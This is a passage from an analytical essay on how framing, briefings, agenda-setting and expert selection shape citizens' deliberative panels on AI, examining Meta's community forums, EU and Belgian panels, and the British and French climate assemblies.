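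A list of pros and cons might supply the rival frames that a one-sided article lacks. Druckman and Nelson report a study by Sniderman and Theriault in which some people considered a hate group's rally as a matter of free speech, some as a matter of public safety, and some as both. People given one frame moved towards it, while those given both ended up with the opinions they would have held without any frame. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy*, goes further, arguing that people can get many of the benefits of deliberation by thinking through the competing arguments that political parties offer.

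If that is right, a panel could gain much protection just by reading two briefs from opposed authors before anyone speaks. But the chapter relies on parties to supply the competition, and parties have not taken up most of the questions that AI companies put to panels. Having one author write both the pros and cons is a poor substitute, because both lists can share an assumption, for example that only the wearer of AI glasses has to give permission. Druckman and Nelson also warn that competing frames may not always cancel out, since one argument can be stronger than the other.

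It isn't obvious that framing effects should cancel out. The mixed groups ended up close to the control group, whose members had read nothing. An organiser who spent a weekend informing people about AI would be unlikely to consider it a success if they ended up with exactly the same opinions as people who had stayed at home. Druckman and Nelson admit that they have no basis for assuming unframed opinions are better.

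### Experiments on framing AI

Recent experiments suggest that framing also affects opinions about AI, though their participants read alone and did not deliberate. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used positive and negative newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. Readers judged the positive articles more favourably, and the difference was largest in their emotional reactions. The study treats this as evidence that the framing worked, but a reader can judge an article favourably and still be wary of the robots it describes.

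*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that when an AI-written summary appeared on a page of search results, readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the summary's position. Readers spent about as long on the page with or without a summary, so extra reading time probably does not explain the change. People with more trust in AI were also more persuaded by summaries that stressed benefits. Participants in a deliberation who trust a briefing could likewise be more persuaded by it.

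Emphasizing one concern does not always make people less concerned about others. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about an AI catastrophe but no less worried about AI's present harms. People answering a survey can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a panel choosing one rule for companion chatbots has to weigh concerns against each other, so giving more weight to dependence leaves relatively less for loneliness. Framing may therefore affect verdicts more than levels of concern.

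### Whether participants came to like AI more

Participants in all of Meta's forums were asked whether AI has a positive impact. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has collected the answers from ten national panels, which deliberated separately.

| Panel | Positive before | Positive after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| Germany, 2023 | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
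| Spain, 2023 | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| Turkey, 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The share rose on every panel. One would expect this pattern if Meta's part in writing the briefings had tilted them in favour of AI, but also if people had feared AI out of ignorance and then learned more about it.

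These reports don't show how much of the rise to attribute to the forums, because they don't show whether people who did not attend also became more positive. For 2023, Chang and colleagues report how the control groups' ratings of the proposals changed, but give no control figures for this question. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's table for all three years has none either.

Events outside the forums clearly matter too. Americans were less positive *after* deliberating in 2025 than a different group of Americans had been *before* deliberating in 2023. (The lab's text puts the fall between the two final results at 9.7 points, but its own figures give 7.2.)

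In 2023, participants became more likely to agree with both a criticism of chatbots and claims about their benefits. The share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Agreement that chatbots save companies time and resources rose by 9.8 points in Spain and 4.4 in the United States. Agreement that people will feel less lonely with chatbots rose in every country, by 10.6 points in Spain but only 0.1 in Brazil. Of these results, the loneliness figures are closest to the companion chatbot example, but they don't show whether a brief about dependence would have reduced agreement instead.

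### Subtracting the control group's change

For the proposals, the 2023 control groups do allow a check. Chang and colleagues use a method called difference in differences:

difference in differences = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

News stories, new products and answering a survey twice should affect both groups, so subtracting the controls' change should leave the change that the forum caused. The following examples use ratings from 0 to 10.

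| Proposal and country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: respond to emotional cues if the user is informed | +0.48 | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Germany: be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| United States: use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Spain: use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |

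The participants' changes in all four rows are statistically significant on their own. But the Brazilian controls changed just as much without attending anything, and most of the German change also appeared among the controls. Only the American and Spanish results remain significant once the controls' changes are subtracted.

Of the 36 proposals in this analysis, the difference in differences was significant for 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. With 36 tests per country, about two would be significant by chance even if the forum had no effect. The 11 in Spain are hard to attribute to chance, but the 4 in the United States are not far above that number. The forum therefore changed some opinions but left most average ratings about where they would have been without it.

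Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports majority support for letting chatbots use past conversations "as long as people are informed", and says that agreement rose because of the deliberations. When informing people was the only condition, the difference in differences was significant in Spain, close to zero in Brazil and the United States, and negative in Germany. Support rose more widely for the proposal that also let users see and delete their history, with a significant effect in three of the four countries. Meta's summary omits this additional condition, which seems to have persuaded people.

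Some results count against the idea that framing simply steered participants toward one answer. Approval of chatbots drawing on the perspectives of international organisations, even when these conflict with local ones, fell from 70.0 to 62.4 percent in Brazil and rose from 47.1 to 55.1 percent in Spain. Both changes remain significant after subtracting the controls. If the two panels read translations of the same briefing, it cannot have pushed everybody in one direction. However, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries. Either a common frame or a good argument could explain that agreement.

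#### Where the subtraction can go wrong

The method makes the questionable assumption that participants would have changed as much as the controls did if they had not attended. The organisers invited 3,974 interested people to the event, and 39 percent took part. They assigned 1,502 to the control group, who only had to answer another survey, and 74 percent finished. People willing to give up a weekend to talk about AI may be more open to changing their minds about it, and subtracting the controls' change does not remove that difference.

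The problem is clearest in Germany, where the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, concerned whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations. About half of it came from a fall in support among the controls, who had started more favourable than the participants. Some of this may be regression to the mean.

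The method also cannot detect framing in the questions themselves. The proposals about using past conversations all describe this use as a way to "offer the best user experience", which mentions a benefit but no drawback. This wording could raise support throughout, but the difference in differences would not show it because participants and controls read the same words before and after.

Wording does seem to have mattered for another pair of proposals. One would let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". The other would let all users, informed or not, interact with chatbots in any way they desire "within legal bounds". Since romance with a chatbot is generally legal, anyone who accepts the broader freedom should have little reason to reject the narrower one. The romance proposal does not mention the law, but few people would read it as permission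 to break it. Yet in every country the broader proposal, which does not mention romance, received the higher average rating. The gap between the two ratings can be used as a rough test of whether deliberation makes people less sensitive to emphasis.

| Country | Participants' gap, before and after | Controls' gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.17, then 1.93 | 2.00, then 1.44 |
| Germany | 2.15, then 1.05 | 1.28, then 1.02 |
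| Spain | 1.45, then 1.25 | 1.30, then 0.94 |
| United States | 0.95, then 0.47 | 1.01, then 0.89 |

The participants' answers became more consistent in all four countries, but so did the controls', and in Brazil and Spain the controls improved more. Deliberation may have helped in Germany and the United States. Some of the gap remained in every country after a weekend of discussion.

### What a control group without a briefing cannot separate

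Even a perfect difference in differences would measure the forum as a whole. The 2023 controls received no briefing, heard no experts and joined no discussion. Participants had all three, and many of them also tried the technology. Between the two surveys the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7.3 to 12.3 points, depending on the country. The total effect is therefore a sum:

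effect of the forum = briefing + experts + discussion + trying a chatbot + the ways these affect one another

Comparison with the control group gives one number for the overall effect, and no analysis can recover from it how much each cause contributed. An American who became more positive about AI may have been convinced by one of the pros in the briefing, trusted an expert, liked another participant's story, or found a chatbot useful for something like a recipe.

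Some of Druckman and Nelson's participants read without talking, so the study could partly separate the effect of reading from that of discussion. Among participants who read one frame, reading produced the gap on average, and a short discussion had no detectable further effect. If forums work the same way, the briefing may account for much of the change that organisers credit to deliberation. But the study had no group that talked without reading, so it does not show what discussion does by itself.

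The later forums do not fill the gap. In 2024 the 1,033 controls only answered the two surveys, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The lab's report on the 2025 wearables forum compares the American participants with their controls before the event but not after, so readers cannot calculate a difference in differences.

Participants in that forum became both more favourable to AI glasses and more insistent on limits. The share who thought the glasses would be valuable for developing skills in office jobs rose from 44.9 to 54.5 percent. Opposition to glasses that choose when to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent, and support for letting workplaces and schools set the rules there rose from 62.7 to 80.4 percent. These changes suggest that the briefing did not merely promote the glasses, though a company might still be content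 with customers who like its product and want modest limits on it.

The repeated questions about glasses ten years from now were a weak test of framing. The same people answered both versions after the same briefing, and they gave much the same answers, perhaps because they wanted to be consistent with what they had just said. A stronger test would give each version to different people.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants in the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before finalising an action. Meta's summary is similar. Neither summary gives ratings from before the event, so it is unclear whether participants already held this view or formed it there. The result may also depend on which safeguards the organisers offered, and on whether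 they mentioned that people often approve requests without reading them.

### A test with rival briefings

Organisers could distinguish the effects of learning from those of steering by randomly assigning participants to different briefings. For the one-hour limit on companion chatbots, they could commission a brief on loneliness from a company that makes the chatbots and a brief on dependence from one of the company's critics. Each side would check the other's facts, and both briefs would include the same page of basic information.

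| Reads | Talks with | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | Change without the event |
| One of the two briefs | Nobody | The effect of reading |
| One of the two briefs | People who read the same brief | Whether ordinary discussion corrects a frame |
| One of the two briefs | People who read either brief | Whether a mixed group corrects it |
| Nothing | People who also read nothing | The effect of discussion alone |

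Everyone would answer the same questions, and the discussion groups would either all hear the same experts or all hear none. Suppose that support for the limit stays at 5.0 out of 10 among people who neither read a brief nor join a discussion. Among the unmixed groups, those who read about loneliness finish at 4.2 and those who read about dependence finish at 6.6. The average of these two scores is 5.4, so taking part raised support by 0.4 points overall, while the choice of brief made a difference of 2.4 points. If a real forum had used only the dependence brief, its organizers would have reported a rise of 1.6 points as the effect of deliberation.

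The organisers could then give each group the other brief and ask again. If the groups moved to about 5.5, their earlier verdicts had depended on what they had not read. If they stayed apart, they might have weighed the new considerations and rejected them, or become attached to a position they had already defended aloud. Asking participants whether they would have wanted the second brief before they voted would help to distinguish these two explanations and show whether they felt somebody had withheld information from them.

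If both groups changed their views in the same way, that would not prove they had learned the truth. Both authors might leave out children, for instance, and both groups would then shift together because they lacked the same information. A third brief by someone with no stake in the first two authors' dispute would reduce that risk.

The required sample seems manageable. If ratings have a standard deviation of three points, each condition needs about 140 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point gap, though 200 would be safer because members of a small group influence one another. Counting the two briefs separately gives eight conditions and about 1,600 people, fewer than the 2,653 who completed the 2023 study, although those were spread over four countries. Detecting a half-point gap, about the size of several significant effects in 2023, would take four times as many people.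 An organiser could start with two briefs and unmixed groups only, which would need about 400 people.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the briefing for its poll on the Colorado AI law, so another team could write a rival briefing and compare how the two affect deliberators' conclusions. If the team could recruit enough people, it could do this without the lab's permission or a company's money.

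### Whether knowledge gains settle the matter

Organisers often respond to worries about influence by saying that participants learned something. In 2023 Chang and colleagues asked participants five factual questions before and after the deliberation. Scores rose on all five in Germany, Spain and the United States, and on four in Brazil. The largest gain was in Germany, where the share who knew what a chatbot's "hallucinations" are rose from 39.5 to 60.0 percent. On questions with a single right answer, fewer people chose "don't know" as scores rose, so participants seem to have learned new facts more than they corrected false beliefs.

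Meta may have confused this kind of learning with a change of opinion. In 2024 it wrote that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. That number matches the German gain on hallucinations, while the largest shift of opinion in the report's country tables is about 16 points.

The gains do have some value. Scores on a question about the challenges of using chatbots rose by more than 12 points in three countries, so the briefing must have covered drawbacks. People who know that chatbots invent facts are also better placed to decide which sources a chatbot should use.

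But the briefing contained the answers to all five questions. High scores show that participants absorbed the briefing, and people would absorb a slanted one too. The report gives no control scores for these questions either, so it does not show how much people learned from the news or from taking the same quiz twice.

Knowledge and opinion did not move together in any simple way across the four countries. Brazilian participants gained the least knowledge, but their support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points, the largest effect on any proposal in any of the countries. German participants learned more, but the share who saw AI positively rose by about the same amount in both countries. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern. A better analysis would follow individuals and test whether the people who learned a particular fact were the ones who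 changed their minds about the proposals it bears on.

Even that would not distinguish learning from steering, because a participant steered by the framing may also have learned a great deal. In the test with rival briefings, both groups could get full marks on a quiz about the shared page of facts and still finish 2.4 points apart. A quiz would reveal more if it included questions written by the author of the other brief. Readers of the loneliness brief might then find that they can explain how a companion chatbot works but not how the company that sells it makes money.

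## Questions that participants are not asked

In the proposed test of rival briefings, participants would decide whether a companion chatbot should end conversations after an hour, but not whether a company should sell a chatbot that acts as a partner. Whoever decides what to leave out has *agenda power* and can use it to steer a deliberation even when every listed option gets a fair hearing.

### The second face of power

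In 1962 two American political scientists, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argued that power has two faces. People exercise the first when they win an open dispute, and the second when they limit discussion to matters that do not threaten them, so that a dispute never starts. Such disputes never reach a vote, so a researcher who studies only recorded votes will miss the second face.

Bachrach and Baratz were criticising scholars such as Robert Dahl, who had studied power by finding out who got their way in open disputes. Dahl later made control of the agenda one of his five criteria for a democratic process, which requires that citizens have the "exclusive opportunity" to decide how matters get onto it. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood apply the criteria to mini-publics and find that they have done badly on agenda control. O'Flynn and Sood partly blame funding, since the organisations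 that pay for a mini-public usually want a particular question answered.

O'Flynn and Sood do not expect every institution to meet every criterion, because the democratic system as a whole matters most. If a parliament sets a panel's question, voters keep some control, since they can replace the parliament. This defence is much weaker when a company sets the question, because its users cannot vote out its managers.

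A small restriction can take an important option away from even a panel with real authority. British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly to review its voting system and, if necessary, recommend another, which would go to a referendum. But the assembly had to keep the legislature at 79 seats. As O'Flynn and Sood explain, this ruled out systems that need more seats to work well. Several commentators think one of those systems might have provided the stronger local representation most members seemed to want.

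Organisers can also steer a panel by choosing which issues it discusses together. In another of O'Flynn and Sood's examples, an organisation that opposes immigration could pair immigrants' rights with terrorism, while one that favours it could pair them with the free movement of capital. Each discussion could be balanced, yet participants in the two discussions would probably have different things in mind when they voted on immigrants' rights.

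Every agenda leaves out almost all possible questions, so an omission alone proves little. It is more suspicious if participants tried to raise the missing question, if they wanted something that only a missing option could have given them, or if the people who drew up the agenda stood to lose from the answer.

### The European panel on virtual worlds

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) studied how organisers shaped two panels on digital technology. They attended all three sessions of each panel, followed the plenaries and as many working groups as they could, and took extensive notes. They interviewed organisers and talked with moderators, facilitators and participants. They also grouped the speakers by type of organisation and the recommendations by theme. One researcher coded the recommendations and the other checked the coding.

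The European Commission, the EU's executive, held the first panel in 2023. It was about virtual worlds, or metaverses, which are digital environments that people enter through a headset or an avatar. The Commission invited 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states to three weekends of meetings. According to the Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), 140 attended at least one session and 127 attended the last.

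In the panel's remit, the Commission asked which "vision, principles, and actions" should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds. Petit and Oleart object that this wording took the development for granted. The Commission did not ask participants whether the EU should support virtual worlds at all. Contractors drafted the remit with two Commission departments, one of which was preparing the Commission's policy on virtual worlds. One of the contractors, the French consultancy Missions Publiques, had lobbied for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic.

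Before the first session, participants received an information kit, the European Commission's *European Citizens Panel virtual worlds* (2023). The first benefit it describes is trying on clothes online, and uses in medicine and education come later. Petit and Oleart take this as a sign that the organisers addressed participants mainly as consumers. However, the kit's section on pitfalls covers addiction, sexual assault, misuse of personal data and the "risks of abuse of power by a small number of major actors". The section leaves out the energy that virtual worlds consume, which fits Petit and Oleart's complaint about neglected questions. Participants still took up the subject, and one of their recommendations would make companies pay for their pollution.

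Commission staff were the largest group of experts in Petit and Oleart's count, followed by academics and then by company representatives and IT consultants. The Commission's own list contains eight of its staff, five outside members of the Knowledge Committee, the panel's advisory committee, and eight other outside experts and practitioners. These last eight included people from the carmaker Renault and the consultancy Accenture, but also from a consortium of investigative journalists and a group that promotes citizen participation.

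Petit and Oleart's more serious complaint is that the organisers explained little about the speakers' interests. When a Renault director spoke at the second session, the organisers played a three-minute company video celebrating Renault's use of virtual worlds in its factories. They did not say it was promotional, and nobody offered a critical view of it.

Early in the first session, participants made collages of utopian and dystopian virtual worlds in 2050. They could question the Knowledge Committee only on the last day, after they had recorded the ideas that their recommendations would build on. The committee answered in a short round at the end, while an improvised theatre group gave comic answers to the same questions. The European Commission defends the comedy as a "more direct and emotional contact" with the topics.

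Over the three sessions, participants submitted more than 150 written questions. Experts answered 30 in writing between the first and second sessions and dealt with the rest in person. On the day the groups finished their recommendations, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. Petit and Oleart treat this as a failure to inform participants, though the kit had told them that no agreed definition exists.

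More than a quarter of the panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development or the labour market. Petit and Oleart write that only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation. They conclude that the panel mostly followed the EU's pro-business policy.

The published text does not support those counts. Besides the two recommendations that Petit and Oleart have in mind, one calls for new regulations requiring companies to use a standard way of asking for consent to collect data. Another calls for an EU legal act on personal data. A third proposes a regulation on when people may stay anonymous online, with sanctions for service providers that break it.

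Participants also rated each recommendation from 1 to 6. The anonymity regulation averaged 5.4, the second-highest score, and the legal act on data averaged 5.3. Public funding for the development of virtual worlds averaged 4.8. The panel wanted Europe to succeed in this industry but was at least as keen to regulate it.

Participants were not asked whether public money should support virtual worlds, but they came close to the question. One of the eight values they adopted was that using virtual worlds should be a free choice, "without disadvantages for those who are not participating". That would protect people who don't want to use the technology, but it is not a judgment on public funding.

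### The Belgian panel on AI

Belgium's foreign ministry held the second panel between February and April 2024, while Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments meet. Sixty randomly selected Belgians met in Brussels over three weekends. The ministry asked for their views on the further development of AI in Europe, its risks and opportunities for society, and what public and private organisations should focus on over the next five years.

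Petit and Oleart think this remit also treated the development of AI as inevitable. That criticism fits the virtual worlds panel better. This remit asked for a view of AI's further development, so participants could answer that it should slow down or stop. The virtual worlds panel was asked what should guide development, and its members would have had to reject the question to give that answer.

The organisers gave no briefing at the start because they wanted to hear what people thought and felt about AI before defining it. Participants instead saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and received a list of books, films and television series. The list included a book by Microsoft's president and another by a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, along with *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Black Mirror*. The demonstrations and the list probably still framed the subject in some of the ways a briefing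 would have.

More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart note that trade unions were absent, as were critical groups working on data rights, labour and digital justice. They also describe an exchange after a talk on AI in defence. A participant remarked that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted and called on someone else, although the expert later briefly acknowledged the point.

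Petit and Oleart's strongest evidence concerns the last session, for which the organisers changed the selection of experts. The organisers told them that participants had been very critical of AI in the early sessions and that the change was meant to "re-balance" this. The organisers were responding to the opinion participants were forming. Adding a missing viewpoint can be reasonable, but Petit and Oleart had heard no outright criticism of AI from the earlier experts that needed balancing.

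The panel finished with nine key messages. Petit and Oleart read these as expressing worry about risks but prioritising European leadership in a global AI race, private investment and partnerships between government and business, with little attention to social or environmental effects. However, the panel's report, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), has a chapter on the economic system and power relations and another on AI's ecological footprint. A heading in the presidency's press release, published by Press Club Brussels, also lists environmental impact, deepfakes and economic systems as the "urgent concerns". Participants therefore did consider these subjects, though perhaps superficially.

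### Whether the panels were "citizenwashing"

Petit and Oleart accuse public institutions of citizenwashing, the same charge that critics make against company forums. The definition they adopt also includes having no intention of taking participants' views seriously. They argue that large technology companies had already influenced EU policy through lobbying, and that the organisers then limited the panels to questions compatible with that policy. Participants endorsed the policy, and the institutions could present the result as the will of ordinary citizens. Barisione had observed in 2012 that institutions are tempted to use deliberation to gain extra legitimacy for decisions they have already made.

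The weakest part of the argument is the inference that organisers influenced the panel because its recommendations agree with public policy. Petit and Oleart say there is nothing wrong with such agreement. Participants might support investment because the organisers steered them towards it, or because they want jobs in Europe and do not want to depend on American companies. The recommendations would be the same in either case.

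A comparison panel with a wider remit and different experts could have helped to separate these explanations, but there was none. Davies (2024) offers a rough comparison in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, which found that many of the nine messages resembled those of the People's Panel on AI, held by his own organisation, Connected by Data, in November 2023. If different organisers got similar answers, the Belgian framing may have mattered less than Petit and Oleart suppose. However, both groups could have come across the same popular ideas about AI, and Davies compares the messages only in general terms.

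Petit and Oleart also acknowledge that their study is interpretive. They tried to limit bias by questioning each other's readings and comparing notes with other observers. At the Belgian panel they could follow only the French-speaking working groups. This method is good at revealing things that official reports leave out, such as the moderator's interruption, but it cannot show how many participants would have voted differently under another remit. The miscounted recommendations show how easily an interpretation can affect what researchers notice.

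The European Commission's use of the recommendations gives the charge better support. The Commission names five that its July 2023 policy on virtual worlds addressed, on funding, forums for cooperation, teacher training, health research and European leadership. The health recommendation would oblige companies to cooperate with researchers, but none of the five is mainly about new legal duties for companies. The five leave out the legal act on data and the compulsory consent mechanism. The Commission says that recent and proposed laws already reflect many of the panel's concerns, and that separate work on digital identity covers the anonymity proposal.

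The information kit given to participants suggests a reason for this selection. Their work was to feed into a "non-legislative initiative", so the Commission had ruled out a new law before anyone met. Participants could ask for binding rules, and did, but the initiative could not contain any. This is agenda power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, and the evidence for it does not depend on how anyone interprets the discussions.

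The evidence shows that the organisers set narrow limits, that the Belgian organisers reacted to criticism of AI by changing the experts, and that the Commission acted mainly on requests that fitted its plans. But it does not establish the intention that "citizenwashing" implies. Officials who sincerely wanted advice on a policy they were already writing might have done much the same.

### The case for a narrow remit

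The organisers see the panels very differently. Bürgerrat's *Virtual worlds for everyone* describes the Commission's policy as "largely inspired" by the 23 recommendations, while Petit and Oleart think the Commission kept the panel's contribution mostly separate. DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens Assemblies Work* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, as saying of such panels that "this form of democracy works". A Belgian panellist quoted in Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* called the experience "highly educational and inspiring" and hoped for concrete action. Participants' satisfaction supports the organisers' view, but participants would find it hard to notice that an option was missing if nobody had mentioned it.

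Commissioners have good practical reasons to ask a narrow question. Twenty people with five hours to talk have 15 minutes each, and a question about the whole future of AI would use up that time quickly. A panel can also influence a decision only if the commissioner has the authority to make it and has not yet done so. The Commission department that helped to write the remit was about to write a policy on virtual worlds, so it could use advice on what to include. Companies in America and Asia would have continued to develop the technology even if the panel had recommended abandoning it.

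These reasons justify limiting the questions a panel considers, but not presenting its answer as if it had considered broader ones. For example, a panel that advises on what a policy should contain has not endorsed the decision to have that policy.

### The British and French climate assemblies

Two citizens' assemblies on climate change show what can happen when organisers choose different limits. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) compares them using the researchers' observations, the materials given to members and the final reports.

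| | United Kingdom, 2020 | France, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Six parliamentary committees | President Emmanuel Macron |
| Question | How to meet the legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice" |
| Members | 108 | 150 |
| Meetings | Three weekends in person, three online | Seven sessions in person, three weekends online |
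| Budget | £560,000 | €5.4 million |
| Source of the options | Mostly expert advisers | Mostly members, with expert and legal help |
| Result | More than 50 recommendations | 149 measures |

The French question was wider partly because a civil society group, Gilets Citoyens, had helped to negotiate it. Macron called the assembly largely in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a planned increase in the carbon tax. The words "at least" let members go beyond the target, and the reference to social justice made fairness part of their task.

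British members mostly judged options that experts had prepared. The group that discussed travel ranked three packages, each combining a date for banning new petrol and diesel cars with a change in how much people drive. The vote split evenly between two packages, so the final report combined them. It recommended a ban by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2 to 5 percent per decade. It left out only proposals from the third package, which would have cut car use by 10 percent per decade. Members could not vote for an early ban from one package and a large cut in driving from another.

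The experts' wording also reappeared in the final report as the members' opinions. One expert's slide included the line "air quality will also improve quickly", and the report attributes to members the view that "air quality will improve quickly". Members may have sincerely agreed, but a reader of the report would think the point was originally theirs.

Towards the end, British members could propose additions, and the assembly supported 39 of them. Two proposals to reach net zero before 2050 failed. Demski and colleagues warn against concluding that an informed public opposed faster action, because members had heard no evidence for an earlier date and the whole assembly had been planned around 2050.

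French members drafted their own measures over several months. Some were far-reaching, such as a law against ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, and a ban on advertising the products that emit the most greenhouse gases. Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", but according to research that Demski and colleagues cite, France has carried out only 20 percent of them in their original form or a stronger one. It has adopted 51 percent in part or with changes and has dropped or not yet carried out 22 percent. This supports the practical case for a narrow remit, since politicians find it easier to use answers to a question they were already asking.

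Although members had more freedom, the organisers still had power over the agenda. They cancelled a scheduled discussion of the carbon tax after some French members objected, and it is unclear whether the rest agreed. Several members of the group on consumption wanted to examine economic growth but had no structured way to do so. At the end, members had to vote on whole blocks of measures, so they could not reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block.

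The remit cannot explain all the differences between the two assemblies. The French one had more time and much more money. The British organisers selected members partly by their attitude to climate change, so that the group would match the population. The French organisers did not, and their members turned out to be more favourable to climate policy than the public. Demski and colleagues also looked most closely at travel in one country and consumption in the other.

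The British assembly's question did not mention fairness, but the assembly still gave it considerable weight, so a narrow question does not stop people from bringing their own values. It seems to have mattered more that experts wrote the options. A wide remit may therefore achieve little if participants can only choose from a list.

### Whether an AI product should exist

Participants in Meta's forum on AI glasses and Anthropic's exercise on chatbot rules were asked how a product should behave, but not whether the company should make it, even though that is the decision on which the company has the most to lose.

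Suppose a hundred people vote on three rules for AI glasses but are not asked whether the glasses should be sold at all. Seventy want the glasses to record only on command, 20 want them to ask the wearer first, and 10 want them to record whenever the software predicts it would be useful. The company can truthfully report that 70 percent prefer recording on command. But if 55 would have voted against selling the glasses, a reader would be wrong to conclude from that report that the public accepted them.

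Rating each rule separately does not solve the problem. One opponent of the glasses might give every rule a zero. Another might give the strictest rule a ten to limit the damage, and the organisers would count that answer as strong support. A verdict on behaviour therefore means only that the company should follow these rules if it sells the product.

One objection is that the public already decides whether a product should exist, because a product that nobody buys will disappear. This works fairly well for a flight-booking agent that affects mainly its customers. But bystanders recorded by someone else's glasses, or job applicants rejected by an employer's software, never had the chance to refuse the product. Buyers may also have little choice if a company adds an AI system to a phone or an office program they already depend on.

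A stronger objection is that a company's panel is the wrong body to ask. If Meta's participants rejected AI glasses and Meta complied, a competitor could still sell them. A decision about a whole product category needs a public authority that can bind every company. Organisers other than AI companies do ask panels wider questions. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss university, held a four-day citizens' assembly, which the center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* introduces by asking what role people want AI to play. Landemore's proposed assembly on the pace of AI would go further. These organisers have interests too, and a centre that studies AI is unlikely to be indifferent to the technology.

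Asking participants whether a product should exist matters more for some products than for others. Few people would object to a chatbot's existence because they dislike the sources it cites, so a panel on sources can reasonably skip the question. But many people might object to a chatbot designed as a romantic partner, or to glasses that never stop processing what they see. A company may have good reasons not to let a panel decide whether such a product is sold, but it could still ask participants in the closing survey whether they would prefer that nobody sold it. The answers would not bind the company, but they would show how many of the votes for strict rules came from people who did not want the product at all.

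## Balanced expert panels

Even if a company let participants reject its product, they would still have to learn about the product from somebody. Organisers usually try to limit any one tutor's influence by inviting a balanced panel of experts, but "balance" has at least four meanings:

- *Equal time*: every position gets the same number of speakers or minutes.
- *Proportional weight*: each position gets a share of the panel that matches its support among experts.
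- *A spread of interests*: the speakers stand to gain or lose from the decision in different ways.
- *A spread of disciplines and lived experience*: the speakers know about different parts of the subject, from study or from having gone through it.

A panel can represent varied interests without giving speakers equal time or including opposing positions. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 citizens' summit on climate change in England. A government speaker had 20 minutes, while speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five minutes each, and nobody presented an opposing argument.

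### Eight speakers on catastrophic risk

Suppose a government asks a citizens' assembly how to respond to the possibility that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The organisers have room for eight speakers.

| Rule | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Equal time | Two who would stop the development of more powerful models, two who would slow it, two who would continue with current safeguards, two who would speed it up |
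| Proportional weight | Five AI researchers who would slow or stop development, three who would not |
| Spread of interests | A large AI company, a start-up that uses its models, an insurer, a trade union, a civil liberties group, a hospital, a defence ministry, a country with no large AI company |
| Disciplines and lived experience | A machine-learning researcher, a security engineer, a virologist, an economist, a lawyer, a historian of arms control, a nurse who worked through a cyberattack on a hospital, a person who had to leave home after a nuclear accident |

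The balance of the equal-time panel depends on how the organisers count positions. They listed stopping and slowing AI development separately, so half of the speakers want restraint. If they had combined these positions, only about a third would.

The organisers need a survey to set the proportions of the proportional panel. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models. A panel of eight would need at least five speakers with that view to reflect the majority. Another survey could produce a different panel. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent supported it. A panel based on those figures would have three speakers opposed,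 two in favour and three who take neither side.

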